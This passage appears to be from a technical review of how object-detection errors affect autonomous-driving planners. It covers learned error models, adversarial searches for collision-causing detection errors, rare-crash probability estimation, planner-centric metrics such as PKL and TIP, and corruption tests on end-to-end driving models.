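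Most of the improvement in precision and position seems to come from the extra queries for ghosts. Without them, EMPERROR's differences from DETR3D rise to 0.051 for precision and 0.115 for position, almost the same as for the best per-object networks.

Fixed noise is by far the worst match, but the ranking doesn't account for how errors change from frame to frame. EMPERROR generates each frame separately, with no mechanism for carrying an error into the next. Piazzoni and colleagues' simpler model carries misses forward. They also describe two earlier models that learned from private data how errors develop over time.

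### Searching for errors that cause a collision

The planner in these tests is the simple imitation-learned one described earlier. Because the planner and EMPERROR are both neural networks, the researchers can calculate how a small change in *Z* would change the planned path. They search for the error pattern that maximises

$$C=-\min_{n,t}\,d\big(\hat\tau(t),s_n(t)\big)+\lambda\sum_n\log p(z_n),\qquad |z_n-\mu_n|\le\kappa\,\sigma_n$$

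The first term rewards plans that pass close to the true position *s* of another object at some time *t* in the next three seconds. The second term penalises unlikely error patterns. κ limits how many standard deviations each hidden number may move from its mean.

The search begins at the mean and takes up to 100 steps. After each step, the software checks whether the car's planned outline overlaps another object's true outline. It makes up to five attempts per scene, each time excluding the object it targeted before.

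The κ limit alone would allow implausible errors. At κ = 3, all 32 numbers for a box could move three standard deviations at once, which would almost never happen by chance. The penalty discourages such errors. With the researchers' setting of λ = 0.1, moving one number by three standard deviations adds a penalty equivalent to 0.45 metres of distance to the other object, and moving all 32 that far adds the equivalent of 14.4 metres.

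The table compares the planner's collision rates with and without the search.

| Detector | Real detections | Typical EMPERROR output | Search, κ = 1 | Search, κ = 2 | Search, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

EMPERROR's typical output leads to nearly the same collision rate as real detections, which supports using it as a substitute, although the collisions could occur in different scenes. At κ = 3, the search raises the rate by 65% for DETR3D, 85% for BEVFormer and 75% for StreamPETR, which means collisions in 2.3 to 2.8 more scenes per hundred. Even after this search for the worst plausible errors, the planned path hit nothing in about 94% of scenes. Some of those scenes may still have a dangerous error pattern that the search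 did not find.

The errors mainly changed the planned speed, making the planner brake suddenly or accelerate in stationary traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that this comes from the large share of straight-ahead driving in the training data. They do not report how many collisions followed braking and how many followed acceleration. This matters because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, so a car behind would hit the braking ego vehicle even if a real driver would have stopped.

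### How much the collision rates prove

The result shows that modest detection errors can turn an acceptable plan from an imitation-learned planner into a collision course. In the search on DETR3D, the median and spread of the errors in successful attacks were no larger than those of the detector's real errors. But this comparison pools errors across many boxes, so an error pattern can pass it with one unusual error on the car directly ahead if all the other boxes are accurate.

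It is less clear whether the car would really crash, because an open-loop test does not show whether it would recover in later plans. Many of the collisions would happen only if errors kept pushing the plan in the same direction for a second or more, and an error model that ignores time cannot show how often that occurs. A tracker might also have removed brief errors, but the tested planner had none upstream.

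The researchers tested one prototype planner and trained a separate version on each detector's output, so each version had already learned from its detector's typical mistakes. A planner trained only on true objects might be more vulnerable, but they did not test one. They also do not report a collision rate for planning with true objects, so it is unclear how much of the original 3.4% collision rate comes from detection errors.

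### Estimating the probability of rare crashes

A search for the worst case does not measure how often it happens. Random sampling can, but only if failures are common enough to appear. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) studies a braking scenario in CARLA where failures are too rare to appear this way. A car follows another at 70 km/h with a gap of 15 metres, and the car in front stops abruptly. The following car's hand-written controller brakes hard when the detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. Any gap below two metres counts as a crash.

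The error model is a small network fitted to a camera-based detector's results on 37,498 labelled obstacles. In 10,000 ordinary simulations with this model, the car never crashed. This result only rules out a crash probability above about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

They then used importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If *p* is the probability of a detection result under the error model and *q* its probability under the altered model, the estimate from *N* runs is

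$$\hat{P}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{crash in run } i]\prod_{t}\frac{p(d_{i,t})}{q(d_{i,t})}$$

where *d* is the result at time *t*, detected or missed. If the altered model misses an obstacle half the time and the original model misses it 1% of the time, each miss multiplies the weight of that run by 0.02.

The quality of the estimate depends on *q*. When the researchers set every detection probability to 50%, the car crashed in 77 of 100 runs, but those crashes contained so many needless misses that the estimate was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Their method learned *q* over ten rounds of 100 simulations. It left detection probabilities almost unchanged at safe distances and lowered them as the cars came close. The car then crashed in 52 of 100 runs, and the estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

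That estimate is credible for the error model but probably far too low for a real car. Innes and Ramamoorthy fitted the model to single images and drew each frame's result separately, given the current position of the car ahead. In the model, a crash therefore requires a long series of independent detection errors. If the detector consistently failed to recognise one car in a million, the crash probability would be about 10⁻⁶, or 200 million times the estimate. They mention that the model omits weather and time of day, which can affect many frames in a row.

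### Small errors at the wrong moment

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for detection errors that score well on standard metrics and still cause a crash. They tested two planners in CARLA, one based on optimisation and the other on a car-following rule, so neither was learned by imitation. The car followed the planner's output, while the other vehicles repeated their recorded motion.

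The search begins by hiding one vehicle for the entire run. If this causes a collision, the software looks for the shortest gap in detection that still causes one. It then restores some of the missing detections at random, adds small errors in position and heading, and keeps the changes if the detection score improves and the car still crashes. The score in this table runs from 0 to 1 and penalises long gaps in detection.

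| Scenario | Missed detections, first phase | Missed detections, second phase | Mean position error | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 | 63 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 | 35 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 63 | 2 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 70 | 6 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
| Left turn | 48 | 1 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |

In the left turn, one missed detection and small position errors were enough to cause a collision. The averages don't show that the errors were concentrated when the cars were close together, or that the search sometimes shifted a box step by step in one direction, which misled the tracker. Most of the attacks had better detection scores than 99% of the real detector's results on nuScenes.

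Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues tuned the system until it completed 100 runs of each scenario without a collision under random, typical errors. A hundred safe runs are still compatible with a crash probability of up to 3%. However, the attacks seem to occupy small regions of the space of possible detection errors. When the researchers changed the attacks slightly at random, the share that still caused a failure fell quickly, while the detection scores stayed high for longer.

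### Worst case and expected risk

If *e* is an error pattern, *p*(*e*) its probability density and *H*(*e*) the harm that follows from it, expected risk and the plausible worst case are different quantities:

$$\text{expected risk}=\int p(e)\,H(e)\,de,\qquad \text{worst case}=\max_{e\in E}H(e)$$

*E* is the set of patterns that count as plausible. If one planner crashes in one scene in a billion and another in one in a thousand, a search that finds a crash for each gives both the same result, although the second crashes a million times as often. Even when a pattern has a high probability density, the total probability of such crashes can be tiny if almost every small change to the pattern makes the crash disappear. Sadeghi and colleagues make this point about their own attacks, and add that they cannot show the total to be small either.

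In the EMPERROR experiment, the column for real detections best approximates the expected risk for the recorded scenes, since it uses errors the detector made. The κ = 3 column shows what the search found among errors that are possible under the model. Averaging over many random samples from EMPERROR would estimate the expected rate more precisely, but Hanselmann and colleagues report only the typical output and the search results.

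Worst-case searches are still useful for finding faults. An engineer who sees a planner accelerate in stationary traffic because of a slightly displaced box can investigate the cause without knowing how often it happens. Deciding whether a car is safe enough for the road also requires an estimate of that frequency. The estimate's accuracy is limited by how well the error model represents rare and persistent errors, for which there is the least data.

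### Closed-loop tests and learned features

Work since EMPERROR has extended parts of this approach. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) searches for failures in closed loop, using a language model to make initial traffic scenarios more difficult. It runs each scenario with and without errors in perceived position, speed and lane offset to isolate their effect. It tests a hand-written driving policy in a simple simulator of highway traffic and junctions. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses error models to design controllers that allow for faulty perception, also without a learned planner. *Patronus* still drives on perfect object data but lists noise and occlusion as planned additions.

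End-to-end models need a different kind of error model, because their planners may receive learned features (long lists of numbers without a fixed meaning) instead of boxes. Hanselmann and colleagues name this as a future extension of EMPERROR. The closest existing method is older than EMPERROR. During training, *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) adds harmful noise to the features that pass between the modules of UniAD, and to the corresponding features of VAD, another end-to-end model. It limits only the size of the noise, so the disturbed features need not resemble any mistake the perception modules really make. *AD$^2$* (2026) tests end-to-end models in closed loop, but it attacks the sensor input.

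None of these studies combines an error model fitted to a real detector, errors that persist realistically, and an imitation-learned planner driving on those errors in closed loop. Zhu and colleagues' test of Diffusion Planner on real detector output comes closest, but it measures ordinary errors and does not search for dangerous ones. One way to search for dangerous errors that also persist realistically would be to let EMPERROR's latent variables change only slowly between frames. Researchers would first have to measure how long error patterns last in recorded detections.

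## Which detection errors change how the car drives

A detection error is decision-relevant if correcting it would change the plan. Missing a van in the car's own lane is usually relevant, while detecting a pedestrian who isn't there on the far pavement usually is not. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) applies the same test to uncertain detections, counting them as relevant only if resolving the uncertainty would change the plan.

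The answer depends on the planner and on what the car is doing, since a van that matters to a car going straight on may not matter to one about to turn. It also depends on a threshold, because a neural network's output shifts slightly with almost any change to its input. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, set a threshold for PlanT 2.0, an object-based planner that learned to imitate the expert program PDM-Lite from 500,000 scenes. They removed one object at a time from the planner's input, as a missed detection would, and compared the new plan with the original:

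$$R_o=\max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{ADE_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

Δ*v* is the change in planned speed and *ADE* the average displacement of the planned path. An object is relevant if *R* exceeds 1.

The two constants come from a separate test in which the researchers gave the planner the same objects in a different order. Reordering them alone changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s in about 1% of cases, and shifted the path by more than 1.5 metres about as often. An imitation-learned planner's output can therefore change substantially without any detection error. The high threshold also excludes real effects. For example, a missed object that would have slowed the car by 1.5 m/s counts as irrelevant.

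This method needs an extra run of the planner for every object. Attention weights, which control how much information from each object flows into the plan, need no extra runs because the planner already computes them. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found that these weights identified relevant objects well on straight single-lane roads but less well on multi-lane roads and at intersections.

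### Plan changes that do no harm

Perception errors can change a plan without making it worse. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) illustrates this with errors about traffic cones.

| Effect of the error | Change in the plan | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives around a cone that is not there | Large | Some lost time |
| The car moves slightly to the right and hits a cone | Small | Collision |
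| The car passes an obstacle on the other side, which is equally good | Large | None |
| The car drives between two ghost cones as it would have anyway | None | None |

To measure harm, one needs a loss function that scores the plan against the true scene. Pham and Ho use one to value a detector upgrade:

$$V=L(\pi(z_{\text{old}}),s)-L(\pi(z_{\text{new}}),s)$$

Here *z* is the object list before or after the upgrade, π is the planner, *s* is the true scene and *L* is the loss. *V* is positive if the upgrade improves the decision, negative if it worsens it and zero if it makes no difference. Most detection metrics contain neither π nor *L*.

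### Average precision and the nuScenes score

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision *p* against recall *r*:

$$AP=\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines the mean of AP over classes, mAP, with the errors of the boxes that match real objects:

$$NDS=\frac{1}{2}\left[mAP+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,e_k)\bigr)\right]$$

The five errors *e* are in position (metres), size, heading (radians), velocity (metres per second), and attributes such as whether a vehicle is parked. The score caps each error at 1, so an average velocity error of 10 m/s lowers it no more than an average error of 1 m/s.

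Neither formula accounts for the car's path. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that a false detection directly in front of the car lowers AP roughly as much as one 30 metres behind it. Some later metrics add context without running a planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) modifies AP to separate safe from unsafe errors, and the effort-based metrics described earlier calculate the braking or steering an error would require.

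### PKL, a metric built on a learned planner

Philion and colleagues' own metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), compares the plans that a neural planner makes from true and from detected objects. They trained the planner on 1.2 million recorded trajectories of cars in nuScenes, using true objects as input. It divides the area around the car into cells 30 centimetres wide and estimates the probability that the car will be in each cell, at quarter-second steps over about four seconds. This is imitation learning, so PKL directly measures how one imitation-learned planner responds to detection errors:

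$$PKL=\sum_{0<\Delta\le T}D_{KL}\Bigl(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*_{\le t})\,\Big\|\,p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o_{\le t})\Bigr),\qquad D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The car's future position is *x*, the true objects up to time *t* are *o*\*, and the detected ones are *o*. PKL is zero if the planner assigns the same probabilities to *x* given *o* as given *o*\*. It is large when the planner assigns low probability given *o* to positions that are likely given *o*\*.

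To test sensitivity to missed detections, Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene. PKL was higher, meaning worse, when the missing vehicles were close or fast, while NDS stayed roughly the same. To test false detections, they inserted a one-metre box at each point of a grid, and PKL was highest along the car's most likely path. They also scored the real output of MEGVII, a leading detector at the time. Most of the scenes with the highest PKL contained false detections near the car. In the worst one, a false box made the truck ahead appear to move backwards, and the planner predicted that the car would stop.

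They then asked crowdworkers which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes chosen because PKL and NDS disagreed on them. People agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses, though some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task. The result supports PKL as a match for human intuition, but it doesn't show that PKL predicts crashes.

PKL also doesn't measure which way the plan changed. In an invented example, a planner gives a 90% probability to continuing and 10% to stopping, and a ghost reverses these figures. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76. If a missed pedestrian changes the probabilities from 90% for stopping to 90% for continuing, the divergence is also 1.76, although the first error causes a needless stop and the second would probably cause a collision.

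### Adding the cost of each action

Li and Yang's metric, TIP (short for the paper's title), includes costs. It requires a planner that assigns a utility to each possible action and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Let *p* be the true state of the world, *q* the detected one and *a*\* the best action given the truth. For every alternative *a*, the metric compares how strongly the planner prefers *a*\* under the two descriptions:

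$$\Delta\xi(a)=\bigl[EU_q(a^*)-EU_q(a)\bigr]-\bigl[EU_p(a^*)-EU_p(a)\bigr],\qquad TIP=\min_a\Delta\xi(a)$$

In one of Li and Yang's examples, a car two metres wide drives along the middle of a road. A cone stands between two and three metres to the left of the centre line, but the detector places it less than one metre to the left. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10 and braking hard has a utility of −5. Driving on is better than braking by 5 given the cone's true position but worse by 5 given the detected position, so TIP is −10. If the detector had placed the cone 1.5 metres to the left, still outside the car's path, TIP would be zero. Li and Yang call the part of an error that affects such comparisons planning-critical and the rest planning-invariant.

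TIP can be negative even if the plan stays the same, because an error may make the best action look worse but still better than the alternatives. TIP therefore also detects errors that bring the planner closer to a wrong decision.

Li and Yang tested TIP on 1,000 recorded scenarios with a conventional modular planner, not an imitation-learned one. They scattered ghost vehicles over 70 by 30 metres around the car and, separately, deleted real vehicles at random. TIP and PKL both worsened as Li and Yang added more errors. NDS also fell, but levelled off for some kinds of error, such as large velocity errors.

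A more specific test placed a single undetected obstacle in front of a car travelling at 14 m/s, which could brake at no more than 4 m/s² and needed about 30 metres to stop. PKL gave the miss its worst score when the obstacle was closest. TIP's worst score was at 30 metres, because the car would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres even if the obstacle had been detected.

This ranking seems to rate a slower collision as little better than one at full speed. A stopping distance of 30 metres includes about 5.5 metres travelled before the brakes take effect. If the car detected the obstacle at 20 metres, it could brake for 14.5 metres and hit it at about 9 m/s instead of 14, with 41% of the energy. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness, since it braked as hard as its limit allowed only if that could prevent the collision.

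Ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenarios on which TIP disagreed with another metric. They agreed with TIP 82% of the time when the other metric was NDS and 61% of the time when it was PKL.

TIP is harder to apply to an imitation-learned planner, which has no utility function. Li and Yang replaced the utility with the probability that Philion and colleagues' planner assigns to each action. The resulting score measures how much an error weakens the planner's preference for its best action. It no longer accounts for how bad a crash would be, because the planner's probabilities reflect how often drivers took each action.

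### Sixteen detectors and PlanT

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested which detection metrics predict how well a car drives. They connected each of 16 lidar detectors to the original PlanT, also an imitation-learned planner, and ran each combination on 36 CARLA routes of about 1.5 kilometres. A tracker passed an object to PlanT only after it had been detected in four consecutive frames. PlanT received the lane and traffic-light states directly from the simulator, so differences in driving came from the detected objects.

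The table shows the absolute value of each metric's correlation with CARLA's driving score and with the number of collisions, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Signs are ignored because some metrics rise with quality and others fall. The two plan metrics measure the distance between the waypoints PlanT plans from the true objects and those it plans from the detected objects.

| Metric | Driving score | Collisions |
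|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Displacement of the plan's last waypoint | 0.70 | 0.65 |

When the researchers gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, but its correlation with driving score fell. They attribute the fall to the weighting favouring cautious cars that complete less of the route.

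The plan metrics did worse than average precision, although they were the only ones that used the planner. This may be partly because displacement does not distinguish harmful changes in the plan from harmless ones. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL or TIP, so their result is evidence against plan displacement but does not show how well a metric that includes costs would do.

The differences between the metrics are also less certain than the table suggests. Even if the 16 detectors were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.62 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.85, and about 0.47 to 0.92 for one of 0.78. The true uncertainty is larger because the 16 were eight designs, each saved after 36 and after 72 hours of training. All the metrics scored the same detectors, so a paired comparison could separate them better than these intervals do, but the paper doesn't include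 one.

Schreier and colleagues calculated the detection metrics from the same drives that produced the driving scores. If a detector missed a car and PlanT hit it, the miss also lowered the detection score for that drive. Detection scores from a separate dataset might predict driving less well. The correlations also describe averages over whole detectors, so a metric can rank detectors correctly without showing which errors caused the crashes.

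Other studies also find that plan errors only weakly predict driving performance. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared 82 versions of the end-to-end model TransFuser. Standard measures of the difference between the model's output and the expert's driving correlated with driving score at no more than 0.61. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that a combined open-loop score for eight methods had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving, but the correlation for the score's collision component was only 0.45.

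### When detected objects beat the true ones

The closed-loop test by Zhu and colleagues used two planners, the hand-written PDM-Closed and the learned Diffusion Planner. Each event lasted 16 seconds, the planners replanned every half second, and other road users repeated their recorded motion. The table gives the results for each detector, as released and as adapted to the new car, with precision measured as mAP for vehicles.

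| Objects given to the planner | Precision | PDM-Closed: success | PDM-Closed: collisions | Diffusion Planner: success | Diffusion Planner: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True objects in camera view | – | 89.7% | 6.9% | 56.8% | 29.5% |
| StreamPETR, released | 0.029 | 71.4% | 25.8% | 48.0% | 38.3% |
| StreamPETR, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 15.2% | 60.7% | 25.8% |
| Sparse4D v3, released | 0.346 | 79.9% | 17.0% | 56.1% | 31.0% |
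| Sparse4D v3, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 15.2% | 58.0% | 27.3% |
| Autoware's detector, released | 0.204 | 76.3% | 19.9% | 59.4% | 26.9% |
| Autoware's detector, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 12.7% | 58.9% | 27.2% |

Adapting StreamPETR helped both planners considerably. Among the settings other than the released version of StreamPETR, however, precision had little to do with how well Diffusion Planner drove. Over all six detector settings, the correlation between precision and success is 0.95 for PDM-Closed and 0.80 for Diffusion Planner. Without the released version, it falls to 0.81 and 0.09, respectively. These correlations come from only five or six points, but they show that a single very poor detector can create most of a correlation.

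With the adapted StreamPETR, Diffusion Planner succeeded in 60.7% of events, 3.9 percentage points more than with true objects. This difference could be due to chance. A new 16-second event started every second, so neighbouring events share 15 seconds, and the 51-minute recording contains only about 190 periods that don't overlap. With 190 independent events, a success rate of 57% would have a standard error of 3.6 points, although running both conditions on the same events should make the difference between them less noisy.

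If the gain is real, the detectors' errors may have partly offset the planner's own. Diffusion Planner hit other road users in almost 30% of events with true objects, so anything that made it more cautious might have helped. In a separate test with a single camera, the adapted StreamPETR and Sparse4D placed vehicles within ten metres about 5% and 2% too close, respectively. If they did the same here, the planner would have braked slightly earlier. Ghosts could also have slowed it down.

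Another possibility is that the true object list contained vehicles that made the planner drive worse. That list included everything in the cameras' field of view, while the detectors reported only boxes above a score threshold. If Diffusion Planner reacts to distant or irrelevant vehicles, a shorter list could improve its driving. A planner may also rely on cues other than objects. Zhu and colleagues found that a camera-based model used the car's own acceleration to predict braking.

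Running both planners with an empty object list would help distinguish these explanations. PDM-Closed succeeded in 71.4% of events even with a detector whose precision was 0.029, so many events may not require a reaction to any object. If it succeeded equally often with an empty list, the released StreamPETR would have been no more useful than no detector. A higher success rate with the empty list would mean that the harm from false and misplaced boxes outweighed the benefit of correct ones. A lower rate would mean that the detector helped despite its low precision, which is possible because a box more than four metres from the true position counts as incorrect but may still make the car brake.

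The same comparison would show how much Diffusion Planner depends on objects. If it succeeded in 55% of events with an empty list, its 56.8% success rate with true objects would be little evidence of how well it tolerates detection errors. Removing only the ghosts from the detected list, or adding back only the missed objects, would show which kind of error mattered.

### Testing the plan with hypothetical objects

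Removing objects from the list can't show where a missed object would matter, because it isn't on the list. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, insert hypothetical objects instead. Their method, Decision-Guided Speculative Perception (DGSP), decides which parts of a camera image deserve a closer look. For a planner π and a list of detected objects *S*, they define the decision-sensitivity field as

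$$Z(S)=\{x:\pi(S\cup\{o_x\})\neq\pi(S)\}$$

where *o*ₓ is a hypothetical object in state *x*, meaning its position and time to collision. The field contains every state in which one extra object would change the action. It doesn't indicate how likely an object is to be there.

Their main tests use a hand-written controller that keeps its speed, decelerates or brakes hard. For a stationary object *r* metres ahead in the car's path, it calculates the required deceleration as

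$$d=\frac{v^2}{2(r-2-0.4v)}$$

The controller uses *d*, the deceleration the car needs to stop two metres short of an object after a reaction time of 0.4 seconds. It decelerates if *d* is at least 1 m/s² and brakes hard if *d* is at least 3.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, these thresholds correspond to distances of 56 and 20 metres. While the car keeps its speed, the field in which an object would change its action is a strip 56 metres long. Once the car decelerates for a truck, only an object within 20 metres would change its action, and once it brakes hard, no other object would.

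The car may be braking hard for a ghost even when the field is empty, so DGSP also checks the support, a set of detections sufficient to keep the current action unchanged. Removing one object at a time is not enough to find the support. If two ghosts are each enough to make the car brake hard, removing either one leaves the action unchanged. The method that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez applied to PlanT would therefore count both as irrelevant, even though this controller's support contains both.

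The system first runs the detector on a low-resolution image and computes the action, the field and the support. It then runs the detector at higher resolution on the matching parts of the image and updates the object list. If the new list leads to a different field or support, it repeats the process until there is nothing new to check.

Pham and colleagues prove that the resulting action is the same one that high-resolution detection on the whole image would give, if two conditions hold. Detections in the image sections must match those in the whole image, and the sections must cover every object in the field that whole-image detection would find. Real images meet these conditions only approximately. The proof also guarantees only agreement with the high-resolution detector, which may itself be wrong.

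The proof covers two classes of planner. In one, the object that requires the strongest braking determines the action. In the other, the planner chooses from a fixed set of paths and limits each path's score by the most dangerous object on it. In both, objects that are irrelevant individually are also irrelevant together. Imitation-learned networks generally lack this guarantee. A learned planner might ignore either of two parked cars alone but slow down when both are present, and a test that inserts one object at a time would not detect this.

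The proof does not cover PDM-Closed either, but DGSP can still query it. With DGSP, the chosen path was within half a metre of the path from whole-image detection in 97.2% of 12,146 recorded scenes, compared with 91.2% for low resolution alone. Pham and colleagues do not report the same test for an imitation-learned planner. PlanT 2.0's output can depend heavily on the order of the objects, so a field based on small changes in its plan could include many false locations.

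### Does better detection give better driving?

The usual argument for improving a detector is that fewer errors make the object list more accurate, which leads to better plans and a safer car. Results from large detector improvements support this argument. PlanT generally drove better with the better detectors in Schreier and colleagues' study, and adapting StreamPETR raised the success rates of both planners in Zhu and colleagues' test.

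The argument is weaker for small improvements. Pham and Ho compared image resolutions, scoring one decision at a time. The higher resolution changed the loss of a hand-written braking controller in only 273 of 3,376 nuScenes frames. Across all their tests, 34% to 62% of the upgrades that changed the loss made it worse. Most of the planners and controllers were hand-written. They also tested the learned planner behind PKL, but its loss measured distance from the human driver's path, not safety.

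Better detection scores did not reliably show which frames benefited from high resolution. On nuScenes, four measures of detection quality moved in the opposite direction to decision quality in 25% to 51% of the frames where both changed. On a larger set of 850 scenes, using high resolution for every frame did not reliably reduce the braking loss. Using it only on the best frames, chosen with hindsight and limited to at most one in five, reduced the loss by 31%. High resolution therefore helped on some frames, but the harm it did on others offset much of the benefit.

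The DGSP experiments show a similar pattern with a hand-written braking controller. Processing the whole image at the camera's full resolution instead of 640 pixels took about eight times as many pixels, but raised the F1 score for braking decisions, which combines precision and recall, only from 61.4% to 61.6% on average over three datasets. DGSP reached 64.4% with about half the pixels of the 640-pixel version, mainly because it triggered false braking less often. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, DGSP caused 3.07 unnecessary hard-braking events per run, compared with 3.97 for high-resolution detection on the whole image.

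Li and Yang found the same divergence while training a detector. NDS tended to rise over 15 rounds of training, but neither PKL nor TIP improved significantly after the seventh. They suggest that stopping training early may even be better for driving.

More accurate information can make a planner's decisions worse, even though in decision theory extra information cannot lower the expected result of an agent that combines it optimally with what it already knows. Pham and Ho explain that this guarantee does not apply to their upgrades because the new boxes replace the old ones and the planner processes them with a fixed rule that need not be optimal.

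An imitation-learned planner also stops learning once its training ends, and it may have adapted to one detector's mistakes. Suppose a detector consistently places cars 5% too close. A planner trained on its output learns to treat a reported distance of 19 metres as 20. If engineers install an accurate detector, the planner treats a true distance of 20 metres as about 21 and brakes later. The new detector would score better on metrics of box position, but the car would stop closer to the vehicle ahead until the planner was retrained.

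## End-to-end models without an object list

The planning layers of an end-to-end model train on the output of the same perception layers they use on the road, which avoids the mismatch between an old planner and a new detector. These models have no object list in which testers could insert a false object or delete a real one, so most experiments corrupt the camera images instead and measure how the plan changes.

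### Ghosts and misses without boxes

An end-to-end model passes learned features, not boxes, to its planning layers. In such a model, a ghost is a pattern of features that triggers a response to an object that does not exist. For example, a shadow may produce features similar to those of a stopped car, so the planned path ends in front of the shadow. A miss is a real object whose features do not trigger the response the expert would have made.

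Both definitions depend on the plan, so testing for them requires matched images. Suppose one set of images shows a stopped car in the lane, another shows the same lane empty, and a third shows the empty lane with a misleading shadow. If *e* is the ego state and π the model, then

$$\text{miss: }\ \pi(x_{\text{car}},e)\approx\pi(x_{\text{empty}},e),\qquad \text{ghost: }\ \pi(x_{\text{shadow}},e)\approx\pi(x_{\text{car}},e)$$

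The ghost condition applies only if the model brakes for the real car, since otherwise all three plans are the same.

Comparing plans does not show where the fault lies. The perception layers may have failed to represent the stopped car, or the planning layers may have ignored it. UniAD and VAD also output objects that engineers can read, but a car can be missing from that output and still influence the plan through the model's internal features. Models built on vision-language networks often give engineers less to inspect. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models explain their decisions in words but lack detection boxes and confidence scores to support the explanation.

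### Does joint training stop errors from spreading?

The usual argument for end-to-end models is that errors accumulate at the interfaces between modules, and a single network has no such interfaces. Liao and colleagues make this argument for models based on vision-language networks. The argument assumes that no confidence threshold discards weak evidence before it reaches the planner, that features can represent uncertainty, and that the planning loss trains perception to be accurate about whatever matters for driving.

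Removing the threshold helps only if the planning layers use the weak evidence that gets through. *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) tested AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning an end-to-end driving model built on a pretrained vision-language network. With artificial fog over the images, 20.2% of its plans hit another road user. A standard dehazing filter reduced this to 15.8%, about the same as on clear images. The filter adds no new observations, so the foggy images must have contained useful evidence that AutoVLA did not act on. In a later set of scenes, fog barely changed the collision rate, so the result may not be general.

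Look also provides evidence on this premise by comparing UniAD's own planner, which uses the features directly, with hand-written planners that do not. UniAD's planner showed no clear advantage, because the ranking depended on the collision check used. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the interface, because the planners themselves also differed.

Features can represent uncertainty, but the planning layers learn to act on it only if doing so reduces their error on the training data. A jointly trained planner normally learns from features computed on the same images used to train its perception layers. Perception errors are unusually rare on those images, and there may be less uncertainty than on the road. The features can also be wrong while indicating little uncertainty. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation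 in End-to-End Driving*, warn that making a network more confident in unfamiliar conditions may only commit it to a wrong interpretation.

The planning loss shapes perception only where better perception would help predict the expert's path. Other losses can train perception differently. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's training data leaves parked vehicles unlabelled in all but two of CARLA's towns. Training therefore penalizes a network for correctly detecting a parked car in most towns and rewards it for doing so in the other two. The planner may also learn shortcuts from such data, such as distinguishing static cars from moving ones.

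Joint training can therefore preserve information that a threshold would discard. But according to Fang and colleagues, degraded perception features still affect the plan when conditions differ from those in training. UniAD and VAD both show this in the corruption tests below.

### Hiding the hazard from three driving models

Most corruption tests damage the whole image, so they cannot show whether a plan got worse because of poor image quality or because a particular road user had disappeared. Guo and Song separated these causes with a benchmark called HIDE. They selected 691 moments from 80 nuScenes drives in Singapore and Boston. In each, a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist was within 35 metres and close to the path the human driver then took. The nearest hazard was a car in 429 of these moments and a pedestrian in 170.

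They projected each hazard's position into the front camera image and added either glare or a dark, blurred patch imitating dirt on the lens. They placed the damage over the hazard in one version and put equally severe damage at the same height on the far side of the image in the other. They also tested fog, rain and the overexposure that occurs when a car leaves a tunnel.

AutoVLA receives four images from each of three front cameras, covering the last 1.5 seconds, along with the car's speed, acceleration and a navigation command. It plans five seconds ahead. A collision means that the car's planned outline overlaps a hazard's recorded position at the same moment. The table gives its results on the 688 scenes with complete plans. "New" collisions occur only with the damaged images, and "resolved" ones only with the clean images.

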